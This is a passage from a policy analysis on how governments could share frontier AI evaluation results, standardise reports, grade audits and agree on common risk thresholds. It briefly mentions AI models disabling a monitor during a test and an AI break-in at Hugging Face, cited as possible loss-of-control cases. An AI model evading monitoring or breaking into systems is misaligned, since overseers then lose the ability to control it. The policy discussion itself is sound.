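Pooling attempts would also make the results more precise. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones left a confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. If each of the ten members of the international network of institutes ran ten attempts with an identical setup, and 30 of the 100 succeeded, the interval would shrink to about 21% to 40%. A government whose limit was a 50% success rate would need the pooled results, rather than just ten attempts, to be fairly confident that the model was below it.

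Britain and Canada have made a start. In October 2026 they renewed a 2024 partnership between their AI institutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will regularly exchange information on the capabilities of frontier models, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", but they are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

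The word "recognition" in that text refers to security practices. Neither Britain nor Canada has promised to accept the other's finding that a model is safe. The most useful part may be the plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Canadian officials could then learn why AISI was worried about a model without anyone publishing instructions for an attack.

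Joint testing is hardest for the most dangerous abilities. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that each institution keep evaluations to itself if they involve sensitive information, such as pre-release tests for national security threats. For joint tests, they suggest using models already on the market. That is sensible for security, but the results would come too late to help a government decide whether to allow a release.

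If a joint test led to a fine from the AI Office, companies might also become less willing to give AISI voluntary access. The two institutions would have to agree beforehand which findings the AI Office could use in a case, and developers would want to know what they had agreed. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest starting with a memorandum of understanding, which could specify those findings.

### Can one report serve several regulators?

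Many governments can't test a frontier model even with a partner, so they will depend on reports by others. Those reports would be more useful if they all contained the same basic information.

Christoph proposes a standard summary for the reports that developers send to the AI Office. It would identify the model version, the evaluators and their access, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, the statistics they used, the hazards they covered and the known limitations. For adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, it would also state how long the testers had and what constraints they worked under. Regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could use the summary to decide whether the evaluation met their own thresholds. Evaluators could still use different methods, which is an advantage because one method may reveal a risk that another misses.

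Governments would agree on what a report must contain, but each would keep its own safety standards. Christoph calls this recognising results "without full mutual recognition". Developers would save money because they could prepare one package instead of five. He expects the arrangement to appeal most to countries that import AI. Those that want to build an AI industry may prefer their own rules, even expensive ones, because domestic testing gives their experts practice.

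Nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, promised part of this in a declaration they signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and six other companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and create a public repository. How much they publish about dangerous capabilities will depend largely on what they consider sensitive.

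A common format can still hide important judgements. Suppose testers give a model 100 dangerous requests. It carries out 40, tries and fails at 10, and refuses 50. If the testers count refusals as successes, as OpenAI did with Astra, it scores 90%. If they count refusals as failures, it scores 40%. If they leave refusals out, it scores 80%. A government with a limit of 60% could accept or reject the model depending on the counting rule, which may not appear in the summary.

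For the next revision of the Code, Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the points where developers make choices like this, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would have to say what they decided at each point and on what principle, but they could still decide as they liked. The Office could compare companies, see which choices were common and ask the outliers to explain their choices.

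A government outside the EU would benefit too if the developers' answers were public. An Australian official who saw that one company counted refusals as successes and another counted them as failures would know not to compare their scores directly. With the underlying counts, the official could recalculate both scores using the same rule.

The list would not help if developers filled it in with vague phrases, and it could miss choices that nobody had thought of when the Office drew it up. Lena thinks a first version could start with choices that companies have already disclosed, including OpenAI's rule on refusals. That seems wise, since starting with a modest list that officials can correct is better than arguing at length over a complete one.

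Readers also need to know how far they can trust a report, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they have more access to confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally impossible for now.

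The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, not the safety of the model, so an auditor could conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous. The levels therefore suit states with different thresholds, because a government can accept an auditor's factual findings without accepting anyone's view of how much harm is tolerable. A government could also use a smaller safety margin for a second-level report than for a first-level one, which in State B's case would be enough to change the verdict.

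To deal with outdated findings, Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. If a developer removed a filter that the auditors had relied on, every government using the report would know it had expired. This would require continuous monitoring, because somebody would have to notice the change.

The biggest weakness is that auditors may not be independent. Companies usually pay for their own audits and may look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and an official body to oversee the auditors. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test or insure AI and would gain from more demand for audits. The proposals seem sound, but a foreign government would want to see the oversight body working before it relied on the grades.

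### Could states agree on common thresholds?

The most demanding option is for states to agree on some of the thresholds. More governments now seem willing to discuss this. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release. They also asked governments to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to evaluation they can trust.

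Finally, they asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Using a threshold this way would demand fairly little of states. Suppose the institution called a meeting whenever a model could break into well-defended systems on its own. States A and B could both accept that trigger, because neither would be committing to ban anything. They would need to agree on the test and on who runs it, but not on how much harm is acceptable.

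The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The first two have most of the leading developers, and Britain has an unusually capable testing institute. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) noted that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time.

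Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris declaration in November. The United States took part in the talks but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration sets no shared risk limits. Its signatories promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each government can keep its own thresholds.

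Canada wants a permanent organisation called the Technology Stability Board. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a safety organisation with other G7 countries in September (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In December he told reporters that the world needed one very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises asks the EU to support Canada's idea.

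The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates financial authorities, recommends standards and checks whether its members have put them into law, but it can't make binding rules. If the AI board worked the same way, it could recommend a common threshold while national authorities continued to decide about particular models. It would have little power over a government that ignored it, but governments could probably set it up faster than a body with legal powers.

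Burnham announced Britain's plan for a G20 agreement at the UN in September, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). By November the plan was called the Manchester Compact and covered human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). Its core principle is that people must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

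Almost every government could agree with that principle, but to use it as a threshold, they would have to decide what counts as losing control. One government might count a model disabling a monitor during a test, while another might count only a model that its developer can't shut down. Both could sign the compact and still disagree about whether OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face met the threshold.

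Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. The EU hopes that American politics will help. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, although Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects an agreement to take time.

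Common thresholds could help somewhat even without the United States and China. If the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan all refused models above the same limit, an American developer would lose many customers by exceeding it. But these governments could do little about a Chinese model with downloadable weights, because people could copy it from anywhere.

### Would a common minimum be too weak?

A common threshold has to satisfy the most reluctant government that signs, so it may end up at the weakest level, which for A and B would be $500 million. But A can still keep its own lower limit, because a shared minimum standard only prevents states from being more lenient.

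The reply is correct but incomplete. Even a weak minimum could help A. Suppose a third state, C, has no limit, and a developer there has a model that would add $2 billion a year in harm, much of it in other countries. If C accepts the $500 million limit, it will have to refuse the model, and A will be safer without having changed its own rules. A common limit also makes refusals easier to share, because when one member finds that a model exceeds it, all the others have a reason to refuse the model too. Clearances are harder to share, because a model that passes at $500 million may still be far too dangerous for A.

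A minimum can make stricter rules harder to keep. Companies will ask why they should do more than the international standard requires, and ministers who worry about investment may agree with them. Trade law could add to the pressure. Under the WTO agreement on technical barriers, a safety rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. If that agreement covers AI models, B's rule would have this protection, and A might have to defend its stricter one.

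Banking suggests that a shared minimum can leave states free to set stricter rules, but that states can also agree among themselves to limit that freedom. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on a minimum amount of capital that banks must hold to absorb losses: 10.5% of their assets, weighted by risk, plus a surcharge for the largest banks. Switzerland went further and required up to 19% from its two biggest. The EU turned much of the agreement into a single rulebook that limited how far member states could exceed it, despite objections from Britain.

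Governments that want a common AI threshold could protect stricter states by stating in the agreement that the threshold is only a minimum. The agreement could also let members set stricter limits without justifying them to the others, and bar anyone from advertising a model that falls below the minimum as internationally approved. Governments should also not postpone their own rules until the talks finish. Britain has put international agreement ahead of its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail or take years, Britain will have neither a common minimum nor a stricter limit of its own.
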